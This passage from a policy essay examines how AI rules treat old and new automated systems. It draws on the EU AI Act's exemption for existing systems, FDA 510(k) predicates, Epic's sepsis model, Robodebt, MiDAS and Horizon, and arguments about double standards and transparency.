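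The second hiring system would probably be exempt under that test too. But Ferrario meant the test for audits, procurement and liability disputes. It would be generous as a rule about exemptions, because any new product that performed like an old one could be treated as if it had the old one's date.

Some politicians and campaigners object to the exemption itself. Soares (2026) interviewed several of them for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that April, while lawmakers were still negotiating. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called Article 111 "a loophole" and said the delay encourages companies to launch their riskiest systems early, since the Act imposes the most duties on those. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely, and the final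 text fits her reading. Lagodinsky's point about incentives is plausible but is a prediction, and nobody Soares quoted gave an example of a company bringing a launch forward.

### What ends the exemption

Recital 177 equates a "significant change" with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use do not count as substantial modifications if the provider decided on them in advance and assessed them.

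This definition fits exempt systems badly, because they never had a conformity assessment. No document records which changes the provider planned, and it is hard to say that a change affects compliance with requirements the system never had to meet. On a strict reading, almost any update that affects accuracy or fairness could end the exemption, because nobody assessed the update in advance. A lenient authority could instead compare the system's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour and ignore small differences.

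*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) considers changes to a hiring tool that has already passed its assessment. The paper comes from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, and the project had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. In the clearest case, a retailer starts using the tool to judge its own staff for promotion, feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video. CERRE thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider of a new system, with a provider's duties.

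Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the tool each year on the latest applications, which may shift the results for different groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one, and accuracy changes markedly.

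CERRE leaves all four open because the answer depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. It notes that this lets providers choose how broadly to write that assessment. An exempt vendor has no such assessment to rely on. The new language model looks most like a change of design, and the retailer's use of the vendor's own settings looks least like one. The wider range of vacancies raises a separate problem because Recital 177 mentions changes in "design or intended purpose" but Article 111(2) mentions only design. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

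A system can also get worse without being changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates a patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If the first vendor recalibrates its system, the second system may start to miss patients. A rule that applies only when a system's design changes would leave the second system exempt.

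The trigger may also discourage repairs. Suppose the first hiring vendor discovers that its tool undervalues applicants with career breaks. Retraining the tool could end its exemption and require a full conformity assessment, so the vendor may leave the fault alone.

### Old medical devices and new ones like them

Before 1976, American manufacturers could sell most medical devices without showing the FDA any evidence of safety. The Medical Device Amendments of that year required approval before sale for the riskiest class but let manufacturers keep selling devices already on the market. The FDA was supposed to later either require evidence for the risky old types or move them to a lower class. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2009 that the FDA still had not finished.

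Congress saw that this arrangement could let makers of old devices monopolise the market while their rivals waited for approval, as the Supreme Court explained in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). A manufacturer may therefore notify the FDA under section 510(k) of the device law and show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, they must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Under a similar rule, the second hiring vendor could have entered the market by showing that its product was substantially equivalent to the first vendor's.

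Under the 510(k) route, regulators compare a new device with an old one, as Huber wanted. Its weakness is that the old device may never have passed a test. The Court observed in *Lohr* that the process focuses on equivalence rather than safety, and that the FDA's 510(k) reviews averaged 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for a full approval. The Institute of Medicine made the same criticism in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) and recommended replacing the route.

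Comparisons can also form long chains, because a device cleared through 510(k) can serve as the predicate for the next one. Suppose a study can't detect a fall in accuracy of less than two percentage points. After ten such comparisons, the newest device could be almost twenty points less accurate than the original, even though each device passed as equivalent to the one before. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL hip through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010 after many patients needed repeat surgery.

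Congress created another exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 for some clinical decision support software, which advises doctors and nurses about patients. Such software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with the kind of medical information clinicians ordinarily use. It must also support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The exemption treats the software much like a reference book, which a doctor can consult and decide not to follow.

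In guidance from September 2022, the FDA interpreted these conditions narrowly. It considered software to fall outside the exemption if it gives a risk score for a specific disease or supports an urgent decision, and it listed a sepsis alarm among its examples of devices. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change doesn't obviously cover sepsis alarms, because a nurse answering an urgent alert has little time to review the reasons for it.

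### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every fifteen minutes. Epic fitted the model, a logistic regression, to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it when it had no FDA clearance and before outsiders had evaluated it on a large scale.

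Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) did so in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the model's scores with actual sepsis cases across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The AUROC was 0.63, meaning that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time. Epic had reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

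At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group an alarm could help most. The study used past records from one hospital system, and Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to local conditions. Epic's different definition of sepsis may also explain part of the difference from its published results. Still, hospitals were buying a model whose published accuracy did not hold up at a large university hospital.

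Epic overhauled the model in 2022, as Ross reported for the health news site STAT in *Epic Overhauls Popular Sepsis Algorithm Criticized for Faulty Alarms*. It changed the definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Much of the original model's apparent accuracy had come from signs that doctors already suspected an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the original model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% using only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% using only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

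Neither kind of exemption would have exposed these faults. If Epic had sold the original model in the EU before the cut-off for medical products, regulators might first have argued over whether a logistic regression is AI. If it is, Article 111(2) would have exempted the model until its design changed significantly, although Europe's medical-device rules would still have applied. The 2022 overhaul changed the inputs and the target, so it would very likely have counted as a significant change, and the Act would then have applied only to the repaired model.

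The FDA would have learned little from comparing a new sepsis alarm with a predicate if the older alarm was equally untested. In April 2024 it authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool from Prenosis, through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device that have no predicate. Later sepsis tools can therefore seek clearance by comparison with a product whose evidence the FDA has reviewed.

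### Why lawmakers exempt the old

Recital 177 justifies Article 111 mainly by reliance. Firms bought and built systems under the law as it stood, and a sudden duty could force a hospital or employer to switch off something it depends on. But this supports giving people time to adapt, which the deadline for public authorities does without making the exemption permanent. The reliance argument is weaker still for a vendor that first sells a hiring system in November 2027, more than three years after the Act was published, and it can't justify exempting a customer who buys a copy in 2035.

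Retrofitting can also cost more than building to a standard from the start. A vendor that trained a model in 2019 may have lost the records it would need to document its data, and might have to rebuild the model. But regulators could require a test of an old system's results and not ask for its design history. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's model this way, using a hospital's own records and the model's scores, and didn't need Epic's training data. Small users may not have enough cases for a reliable test, but a vendor could pool results from several customers.

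Exemptions also raise a question of fairness to firms that followed earlier rules. A manufacturer that ran every trial the law once required can reasonably complain if a legislature later treats its product as though nobody had checked it. This complaint is strongest where the earlier rules demanded comparable evidence. American device makers before 1976 mostly had no such rules to follow, and a European hiring vendor has had to obey data protection and equality law but has never had to prove its system's accuracy before selling it. The second hiring vendor can also complain of unfairness, since it must pay for an assessment that its competitor avoids. Congress addressed that complaint in 1976 by making entry easier for new devices that resembled old ones. The EU could address it by giving private users of old systems a deadline too.

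## What older automated systems have done without AI rules

Exempting older methods from AI rules would matter little if organisations seldom used them for serious decisions, or if the methods seldom went wrong. A survey in Australia gives an idea of how often governments use them for such decisions. Most of the evidence on how they go wrong comes from disasters, of which the best documented is Robodebt. In that scheme, the Australian government used simple arithmetic to demand money from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients without a legal basis.

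### A count from New South Wales

In *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems*, Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues (2025) examined the New South Wales government's automated systems to see what AI rules miss. They started from a list compiled for the state's Ombudsman. Researchers had asked every state department, agency and local council to name the automated systems they used in decisions affecting the public, whether these ran on AI or ordinary programming. The Ombudsman's office checked and extended the answers in early 2024, bringing the list to 266 named systems. Bello y Villarino and colleagues removed local council systems and those that were only planned or already retired, leaving 163. The list contains no police systems because the police are outside the Ombudsman's mandate.

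One researcher then rated every system on whether the EU's AI Act would treat its use as high-risk, whether the state's own AI framework would treat it as a "potentially elevated risk", and whether it is AI under the EU definition. The researcher worked from short descriptions and took one question at a time, spreading the three rounds over several weeks so that earlier answers would not influence later ones. A system meets the state's risk test if any one of six indicators applies. These include directly influencing an official decision with legal or similarly significant effects, running without a person starting it, and producing results that a layperson can't follow.

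For 50 of the 163 systems, the rater couldn't settle both the state's risk question and the AI question. The other 113 divide as follows:

| | Not AI | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially elevated risk | 29 | 20 | 49 |
| Not elevated risk | 34 | 30 | 64 |
| Total | 63 | 50 | 113 |

Of the 49 systems with elevated risk, 29 (59%) are not AI. Since the state's framework applies only to AI, agencies don't have to put those 29 through its risk assessment. The 29 include a partly automated decision tree that helps assign prisoners to security classifications, a tool for managing defendants in the state's drug court, and a program that registers a birth automatically if the parents' form passes a set of rules.

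In the table, 46% of the non-AI systems and 40% of the AI systems carried elevated risk. With so few systems, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that systems labeled as AI have riskier uses.

The 59% is less reliable than it looks. A second researcher rated the risk of 34 randomly chosen systems and agreed with the first on 18 (53%). Random guessing among "yes", "no" and "could not tell" would have produced agreement a third of the time. In 12 of the 16 disagreements, one rater gave a definite answer and the other could not tell. Three of the other four were about chatbots, which the second rater thought risky because they operate by themselves, and the first thought harmless because they only did things like plan tourist visits or answer questions about leave. The last was about a system that automatically refunds motorists part of their tolls. Only the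 first rater considered it an elevated risk.

How the chatbots are rated could change the main finding. The sample was about a fifth of the list, so a rater who always rated chatbots as risky might find around 14 more risky systems in the full list. If all of those were AI, the non-AI share of risky systems would drop from 59% to about 46%. This rough estimate, based on three cases, makes "nearly half" as defensible a summary as "most", though many risky systems would still fall outside the framework. Nobody checked the ratings of what counts as AI, which followed the European Commission's disputed guidelines. That probably matters less, because the researchers found more than 20 systems with descriptions such as "rule-based" or "automated decision trees", and rules written entirely by people fall outside the definition on any reading.

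The 49 systems are high-risk by the state's test, so the survey also does not show that 59% of high-risk systems would escape the EU's Act. By the EU's list of uses, 35 of the 104 systems that could be compared were high-risk, and the article does not report how many of those were AI. The ratings measure what a system could do to people, not what it has done. Bello y Villarino and colleagues stress that agencies may have built and monitored all 29 with great care, and that a person makes the final decision in most of the systems surveyed. Evidence of actual harm has to come from individual cases.

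### How Robodebt produced debts

Australia pays benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services took tax office income figures that covered longer periods, averaged them across fortnights, and compared the result with what people had reported when they claimed.

Take a worker who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13. The worker claims benefits only in the second half of the year, and truthfully reports no earnings. Annual income is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. To see the size of the resulting debt, suppose that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (These rates are invented.)

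| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| True earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not relevant | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the worker appears to owe A$5,850 but actually owes nothing. Averaging overstates the worker's earnings in the second half of the year and understates them by the same amount in the first half, but the understatement doesn't reduce the apparent debt because the worker claimed nothing then. People tend to claim when they are earning less than usual, so an average over the year will usually exceed what they earned while claiming.

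Income averaging is accurate only for someone whose pay never changes. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time jobs are unlikely to have such steady pay. The method fits students especially badly, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

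When the department found a discrepancy, it first told people to explain it. If they did not provide enough information, it decided that they owed the money and took repayment from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, describes the scheme as little more than the full automation of an existing process. Officials had long matched benefit records against tax records, but staff had investigated the mismatches, and the department had raised about 20,000 debts a year. It raised 20,000 a week after it stopped using staff to investigate.

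### What officials knew

Averaging income was unlawful because social security law required the department to use people's actual earnings in each fortnight. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes extracts from the official inquiry showing that government lawyers had raised this problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A policy adviser warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015, a briefing to ministers stated that the department thought new legislation would be needed. By 3 March, officials had drafted a budget proposal that mentioned no legal risk and said no legislation was required. It avoided the legal problem by leaving out averaging and falsely stating that the way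 of assessing income would not change. The Cabinet approved the scheme.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the inquiry that uncovered these documents, found that averaging was inaccurate as well as unlawful. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

According to Beach, the Federal Court judge who approved the latest compensation, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney puts the number of people higher, at 526,000, with 794,000 debts. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records that in 2020 the government cancelled every debt based even partly on averaging, and the prime minister apologised. A first class action brought victims A$112 million in 2021. Their lawyers reopened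 the case after the inquiry's documents supported a more serious allegation, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared.

In June 2026, the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. About 125,000 people have registered for it, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). They can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their category, or have their losses assessed individually. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Beach wrote of many documented deaths connected to the debts.

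An AI law would not have covered any of this, because a program that spreads a total evenly applies a rule that people wrote. But Robodebt was a new system in 2015, built with a very old technique, and it replaced staff who had looked into each case. It is therefore strong evidence against exempting systems based on their technique, but no evidence against checking new systems more strictly than the procedures they replace. A rule requiring stricter checks on new systems, whatever their technique, would have applied to Robodebt and not to the staff it replaced.

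### MiDAS, Horizon and software that fell behind the law

Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar failure with MiDAS, a computer system that looked for benefit fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that MiDAS was designed to run without human oversight and that in 2015 it flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, many of whom had to repay their benefits. A state review found errors in 93% of the fraud cases that the computer had decided (Associated Press, 2017). The state settled a class action for US$20 million in 2022. At the end of 2023, the agency still described its technology as antiquated and due for replacement (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023).

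The 93% is the share of accusations that were wrong. The share of claimants whom the system wrongly accused would be much lower. An error rate like 93% can be acceptable in some systems. Epic's sepsis alerts were false almost as often, but they only told staff to examine a patient. MiDAS's alerts were themselves findings of fraud. Whether MiDAS would count as AI depends on how its designers arrived at its fraud rules, but the damage came from letting it decide cases without human review.

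Horizon, the accounting software of Britain's Post Office, calculated what each branch should have had in its accounts. It did not make decisions about anyone, but its bugs produced shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office held the people who ran the branches responsible. *The Post Office scandal in numbers* (The Independent) reports that about 1,000 of them were wrongly prosecuted, and *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* (Scottish Legal News) reports that more than 10,000 people are seeking redress. The judge who led the public inquiry traced the harm to "misplaced reliance" on Horizon's accuracy (Williams, *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*). The inquiry also found that several senior people knew about the bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in *Post Office Horizon scandal*, Morning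 Star, 2025).

Horizon is hard to cover with a rule about automated decisions, even one not limited to AI, because managers and prosecutors made the decisions and the software supplied the evidence. A regulator who checked only whether a machine had made the decision would have approved the system.

Carney describes two less publicised Australian failures that came to light after Robodebt. In one, software misapplied the law on allocating earnings when the fortnight in which someone earned them overlapped two benefit fortnights. Each mistake was small, but the mistakes affected at least 100,000 people or payments before the government resolved them with retrospective legislation and a compensation scheme. The other failure involved automatic penalties for unemployed people who did not meet their obligations. In April 2022, parliament let officials choose whether to cancel a payment, which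 they had previously been required to do. Nobody changed the software, which kept cancelling payments as if this were still mandatory. Officials took ten months to pause the penalties after recognising the problem.

The penalties case is evidence against exempting systems by date. The Australian software became unlawful because its design was not updated when the law changed. Article 111 of the EU's AI Act exempts old high-risk systems as long as their design stays the same. The exemption lasts until August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, as the Australian software was, and indefinitely for others.

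### Which AI duties would have caught Robodebt

Bello y Villarino and colleagues cite Robodebt and Horizon as proof that simple automation can do serious harm. They want risk-based rules to cover all automated decisions in government, as a Canadian directive already does. Robodebt proves that such harm is possible, but it doesn't prove that the duties in AI laws would have prevented it, even if Australia had had a law like the EU's in 2015 and had applied it to every automated system.

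The department would first have had to assess the scheme's risks. It already had the most important finding, since lawyers had said averaging might be unlawful and a policy adviser had said the debts might be wrong. But officials who kept averaging out of a Cabinet proposal could have kept it out of a risk form too, especially if the agency assessed itself, as agencies do under the New South Wales framework. Even the committee that reviews the riskiest systems there can only advise. An outside assessor who could refuse permission would have been a real obstacle, but Carney doubts any government would accept one. Carney adds that governments don't publicise large savings measures in advance, so outsiders would have had no chance to object before the announcement.

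Carney also objects to sorting welfare systems by risk at all. An assessor who looked at one decision at a time might have rated the misallocated earnings as low-risk, because each error involved so little money. Robodebt would still have drawn attention, since its debts were large and it was expected to save a great deal of money. But the example suggests that risk assessments should count the number of people affected as well as the harm to each.

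A duty to use accurate data would probably not have exposed the fault in Robodebt, because the tax office's totals could be correct without showing when a person had earned the money. An inspector would have had to ask whether the data suited the purpose. No technical skill is needed to see that a yearly total does not suit a benefit that depends on income in each fortnight.

Testing looks more promising, although much would have depended on the test. The program would have scored 100% on a test of whether it correctly spread each person's income over the year, because that was what its designers wanted it to do. It would have been more useful for engineers to work out the debts of a few hundred past claimants from payslips and compare these with the debts from averaging. The comparison would have shown an error of A$5,850 for the worker in the example above.

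The Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a political party's account, says that a 2014 pilot found debts to be 13% higher with averaging than when staff calculated them by hand. If that is right, the department had evidence of inaccuracy before launch and went ahead. An overall excess of 13% could also mask much larger errors, since it could combine correct debts for people with steady jobs and wildly inflated ones for people with casual work. A testing duty would have needed a limit on error for the worst-affected groups, and somebody other than the department to enforce it.

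Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) conclude in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that replacing human oversight and judgement with automated decisions is dangerous. Of the usual AI duties, human oversight is the most likely to have limited the damage, because removing staff made the scheme possible at that scale. Staff who had to investigate each mismatch could not have raised 20,000 debts a week, and they might have noticed that a supposed cheat had been out of work for half the year. But human oversight protects people only if staff actually investigate. An official who sees only the averaged figure and clicks "approve" adds no protection, and a debt based on averaging is just as unlawful if a person signs it.

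The department did not tag Robodebt cases in its files. When the Royal Commission wanted to know how many had reached the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions, staff had to open files by hand and look for suspiciously steady earnings. Carney calculates from the results that only one debt in 2,000 got that far. Logging which cases came from Robodebt would have made the pattern visible sooner and refunds easier. But the government was already losing cases because the tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging, and the department avoided publicity by not appealing.

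None of these duties requires anyone to check whether a scheme is legal. To fill that gap, the Royal Commission recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, include any legal advice on the question when it goes to ministers, and state whether the government's own solicitor agrees. Only two of its 57 recommendations set out general rules for automated decisions. One is for a clear route to challenge decisions, plain explanations, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. The other is for a body that can monitor and audit automated systems.

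Publication might have done more than any duty discussed so far. People challenging their debts did not know exactly how the department had calculated them, and according to Carney the details remained unclear even to the experienced lawyers who took the scheme to court. Any welfare lawyer could have compared a published formula with the statute. The Horizon case also supports disclosure. Senior people at the Post Office knew about the bugs, as officials in Canberra knew about the legal advice, so they would have learned little from one more internal document. They had reasons to keep the information to themselves, and a duty to disclose faults to outsiders would have counteracted those reasons. MiDAS is a simpler case, because requiring staff to investigate before accusing anyone of fraud would have addressed the main fault directly.

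A good argument for the AI duties starts from Carney's question about what would happen if a future scheme had all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. Parliament could have legalised averaging in 2015, as the policy department had suggested. The worker in the example would still have received a demand for A$5,850 after reporting everything honestly, but no court could have ended the scheme on the ground that did end it. Testing and human investigation would then have been among the few protections left. The case for extending AI duties to simple software therefore rests more on a lawful version of Robodebt, and on systems like MiDAS, than on Robodebt as it happened.

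### From disasters to failure rates

Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon show that software can be unsafe even when people wrote all its rules. But a legislator can't use these cases to judge how often such software fails, or whether it fails more or less often than AI. People know about these systems because they went badly wrong, and a licensing program that works doesn't prompt an inquiry.

Suppose a country runs 5,000 rule-based systems and 100 that learn from data, and ten rule-based systems and one learning system cause scandals. Rule-based systems would account for ten of the eleven scandals, but a learning system would be five times as likely to cause one. These numbers are invented, but older software has been around longer and is probably far more common in government, so a list of past disasters would be full of it even if it were safer. Learning systems have also caused scandals. Bello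 y Villarino and colleagues point out that the algorithms in the Dutch childcare benefits affair could learn.

The known cases may also understate how often old systems fail. Robodebt ended because it broke a statute and a court could rule on it. A system that is inaccurate but lawful may never face such a test. Carney gives the example of a formula that sorts unemployed Australians into different levels of help, from a self-service website to well-funded support for people with complex needs. The formula is a decades-old logistic regression, so it might not count as AI under the Commission's guidelines. The government has kept its workings secret, and staff do not routinely review its results. There are no figures on how often it is wrong, so outsiders can't tell whether it has served people well or badly. In May 2026 the government announced that it would replace the formula.

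Calculating a failure rate would require a full list of systems and a measure of how well each one performs. The New South Wales survey is one of very few serious attempts at such a list, and it does not measure performance.

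## When unequal scrutiny is a double standard

Even without failure rates for older procedures, some critics think the public treats AI unfairly. Arkoudas notes in *On AI Ethics and Regulation* that software errors have long been considered the main cause of medical-device recalls, many linked to injuries or deaths, yet never prompted the calls for regulation that AI does now. This overstates the contrast, since Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt made recommendations for all kinds of automated decisions. But the complaint has merit if ordinary software and AI do the same harm and only one of them is regulated.

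A rule applies a double standard when it treats two decision procedures differently although they are alike in every way relevant to the rule's purpose. If the purpose is to protect people from wrongful refusals, the relevant facts include how often a procedure refuses people wrongly, how many people it affects, how much anyone knows about its mistakes, and how easily an applicant can get them corrected. The date it was first sold is not relevant. The EU's AI Act therefore applies a double standard to the two identical hiring systems sold two months apart, at least if its purpose is to protect job applicants. The date could matter if the purpose were to spare firms a sudden expense.

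Newness matters only indirectly, because regulators usually know less about a new system. But they may know just as little about an old one, such as Australia's formula for sorting unemployed people. A rule can also be bad without being a double standard, because a small relevant difference doesn't justify a very large difference in treatment.

### A higher threshold or more checking

A regulator can be stricter with a new system by demanding better results or by demanding more evidence of the same results. Suppose a lender's officials wrongly refuse 4% of creditworthy applicants and a new AI agent would wrongly refuse 3%. (Assume for now that somebody can tell which refusals are wrong.) If the regulator tolerates 5% from officials but only 2% from software, the lender can't use the agent, and a rule meant to protect applicants leads to 10 more wrongful refusals per 1,000 creditworthy applicants.

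There are two respectable arguments for a higher threshold. One is that the new system's mistakes may do more damage. If every lender used the same agent, an applicant whom it wrongly refused couldn't get a loan elsewhere. The other is that designers can often improve a system cheaply before launch, which is why governments require safety equipment in new cars that they don't require in old ones. This second argument works only if designers can meet the higher threshold at a reasonable cost. If they can't, the threshold just leaves the decisions with the officials, whose error rate is 4%.

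Now suppose the limit is 5% for both. The lender has followed up thousands of its officials' decisions and knows their error rate, but nobody has used the agent yet. Testing only the agent is fair here, because the regulator already knows how often the officials make mistakes. It would be unfair if nobody had measured the officials' error rate either.

More checking can turn into a higher threshold by accident, however, if the test is small. Suppose the regulator approves a system only if one with an error rate of exactly 5% would have less than a 5% chance of doing so well. For n test cases and a true error rate p, the chance of making at most k mistakes is

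P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. With 200 cases, the agent may make at most four mistakes. At its true error rate of 3% it would pass only 28% of the time, even though it is well within the limit. The officials would pass less than 10% of the time, but they never have to take the test. With 2,000 cases the agent would pass more than 99% of the time. A safe system can therefore benefit from a longer test, provided its maker can afford one.

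### The replacement argument

The main argument against examining only new systems has three premises:

1. A new system takes over decisions that an old procedure was making.
2. Its effect on safety is the difference between the harm it does and the harm the old procedure would have done.
3. A rule that examines only the new system ignores that difference.

It follows that such a rule can block an improvement. Huber's complaint about aspartame and saccharin had this form. In symbols, if a procedure makes N decisions a year and does an average harm h with each,

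change in harm = N(new) × h(new) − N(old) × h(old)

If the number of decisions stays the same, only the old and new systems' values of h matter. A rule that sets a fixed limit on h blocks an improvement whenever the new system is above the limit but the old one is worse. It can also admit a system that is below the limit but worse than the one it replaces, so comparing old with new doesn't always favour the new.

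The premise that a new system takes over existing decisions often fails, because automation lowers the cost of each decision and organisations then make more of them. Robodebt raised the number of debts from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. If staff had been wrong in 10% of cases, they would have produced 2,000 false debts a year. The software would have needed an error rate of about 0.2% to match that total. A regulator who compared only error rates would have approved software that was wrong 5% of the time, even though it would have produced 52,000 false debts a year. Epic's sepsis model gave doctors and nurses alerts but left the decisions to them, so the right comparison is between staff with the alerts and staff without them.

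Extra decisions can also do good. A lender may turn away very small businesses because reviewing their applications costs more than the loans would earn. If software makes those applications worth reviewing, it replaces an automatic refusal, so even a fairly inaccurate system might leave the applicants better off.

The premise about differences is correct but incomplete, because a total doesn't show who is harmed. A new lending model could reduce wrongful refusals overall while increasing them for women. The answer also depends on what counts as the old procedure. An agent that beats a ten-year-old scorecard might not beat the same scorecard refitted to last year's loans, and refitting would be a much cheaper improvement.

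The last premise is too sweeping, because a regulator can study the old procedure first and use its error rate to set the limit for the new one. Even where a rule ignores the old procedure, the argument shows only that the rule can block an improvement. If most of the systems it stops would have made things worse, the rule still does more good than harm. The argument gives regulators a strong reason to measure old procedures, but it doesn't justify ending tests of new ones.

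### Whether machines must explain more than people do

Philosophers have debated double standards mostly in relation to transparency. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) reviewed evidence that human decisions are often opaque too. They worried that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because those critics overestimate how transparent people are. An official can tell an applicant that their income is too low, for example, but hunches also affect the decision, and nobody asks the official to describe the brain processes behind those hunches.

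Zerilli and colleagues relied on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. One can explain a chess computer's move by the currents in its circuits, by the design of its program, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals, for example saying it wants to protect its queen. Dennett called the last the intentional stance. People justify their own decisions this way, by giving reasons, and Zerilli and colleagues thought similar explanations should be enough for machines. A lender might say which facts counted against an applicant and what change would have led to approval.

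Young (2022) reports a explanation from the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues: people ask more of machines because people mistakenly believe they understand how other humans decide. If so, the demand comes from a mistake, but it might still be justified.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) gave two arguments for a double standard. They began with the Boeing 737 Max that crashed on Lion Air Flight 610, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor gave the wrong angle, and an automatic stability system pushed the nose down. The fault that mattered was a design that let one bad sensor cause a disaster. Explaining the crash in terms of reasons, by saying the system "believed" the nose was too high and acted accordingly, misses that fault. Engineers can inspect and change a design in a way that nobody can with a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh concluded that we are more responsible for what machines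 do and should by default demand more from them.

Their other argument concerns systems that may have no explanation in terms of reasons. An image classifier might rely on a complicated combination of pixel values that people have no word for. A second program can produce a simpler approximation, but nobody can check whether it reflects what the classifier used, so the only explanation left is one of the classifier's design.

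The aircraft argument is convincing, but it doesn't favour special rules for AI. The Boeing system was conventional software, so the example supports asking for design explanations for all software, including rule-based systems. Expecting more transparency from machines than from people also isn't a double standard by the definition above. If the principle is that every decider should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost, it applies equally to people and machines, and machines should be more transparent because they can be.

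The argument about unexplainable systems is strongest for systems that process images. A loan model mostly uses facts that applicants understand, such as income and late payments, although a complex model may combine them in ways that applicants don't understand. A description of the model's design would help an engineer find a fault, but it would be of little use to a refused applicant, who wants to know what to change. Different purposes call for different explanations, so whether a demand for an explanation is excessive depends on its purpose.

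*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) observes that a hiring committee might explain a rejection by saying that the references were unconvincing, but never by describing its members' neurons. It traces the harm of opacity to a loss of personal autonomy. That loss can occur whether a person or a machine decides, so the same demand can apply to both. Muralidharan and Savulescu also doubt the value of exposing an algorithm's inner workings, and argue that something else would better serve aims such as fairness and letting people contest decisions.

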